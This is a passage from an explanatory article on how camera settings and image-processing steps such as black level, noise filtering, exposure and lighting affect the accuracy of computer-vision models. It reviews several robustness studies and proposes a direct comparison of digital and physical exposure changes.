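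In a second experiment, closer to a photometric search, Oala and colleagues made every processing step adjustable and searched for settings that reduced the network's performance while changing the picture as little as possible. For the blood cells, the black level and the noise filter were the most harmful steps. The size of a change in pixel values is a poor guide to the harm it does. In one comparison, blurring changed the pictures almost twice as much as adjusting the black level did, but lowered accuracy by about a third less.

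A black-level error adds an offset to pixel values, as channel addition does, but the camera applies the tone curve afterwards. By the formula above, an extra offset of 1% of white raises a black pixel from 0 to 31 but a middle grey only from 123 to 125. Adding 31 to the finished file would raise both by 31. To imitate a faulty black level, a tester therefore needs to undo the tone curve, add the offset and apply the curve again.

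### Solid objects and street scenes

Wu and Tsotsos (2017), in *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms*, used real objects instead of pictures of them. According to *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision* (2019), their data set has 2,240 photographs of five objects, including a bicycle and a potted plant, with one photograph of each object at every combination of seven light levels, eight shutter speeds and eight gains.

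At each of three light levels (50, 400 and 3,200 lux), four detection algorithms worked only at some combinations of shutter speed and gain. They did better with fast shutters and low gain in bright light, and with slow shutters and high gain in dim light. Some algorithms were much more sensitive to the settings than others. The test used only five objects, too few to estimate a model's accuracy, but the pattern suggests that the results on screens and prints aren't due only to photographing flat pictures.

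Researchers can't control the scene outdoors. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tests models that label the regions of a street scene on digital corruptions and on the ACDC photographs, taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. The models' scores on the two sets had correlations of 0.78 to 0.86 for accuracy averaged over classes and 0.69 to 0.77 for accuracy over all pixels. These figures are encouraging for choosing a model, but models that are better in general could score higher on both sets, as in the ImageNet comparisons. The correlations also cover weather and several kinds of digital corruption, so they don't show how well applying a brightness factor approximates night.

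Singhal and colleagues tested day and night more directly, but with computer-generated images. They used a relighting model to render 2,000 day and night pairs of street scenes, and their measure of how typical an image looks rated the daytime version higher in 91% of pairs. The test did not measure how many objects a model would miss in a real night photograph, with headlights, deep shadows and sensor noise.

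### The missing like-for-like test

ImageNet-ES already contains the photographs needed to compare digital and physical changes in exposure directly. A tester could digitally darken a well-exposed photograph of each picture until its average brightness matches that of a darker photograph of the same picture, then compare a model's accuracy on the two sets. Repeating this for a few dozen models would show whether they rank in the same order on both sets. None of the studies described here reports such a test.

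Some of the photographs would also separate the effects of brightness and noise. The brightness at ISO 250, 1/4 second and f/16 is within about 25% of the brightness at ISO 16,000, 1/1000 second and f/9. But the second setting collects only about an 80th of the light, so its shot noise is roughly nine times as large relative to the signal. A model that fails only on the second photograph has a problem with noise, which a brightness sweep would not reveal.

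Studying the effect of light colour would require new photographs. The lamps in the Seoul darkroom can change colour, but the published lighting conditions vary only their brightness and direction. Photographing prints under progressively redder light, first with fixed white balance and then with automatic, would show how much of the tint remains in the image file. Testers could then base the range of their channel shifts on these measurements.
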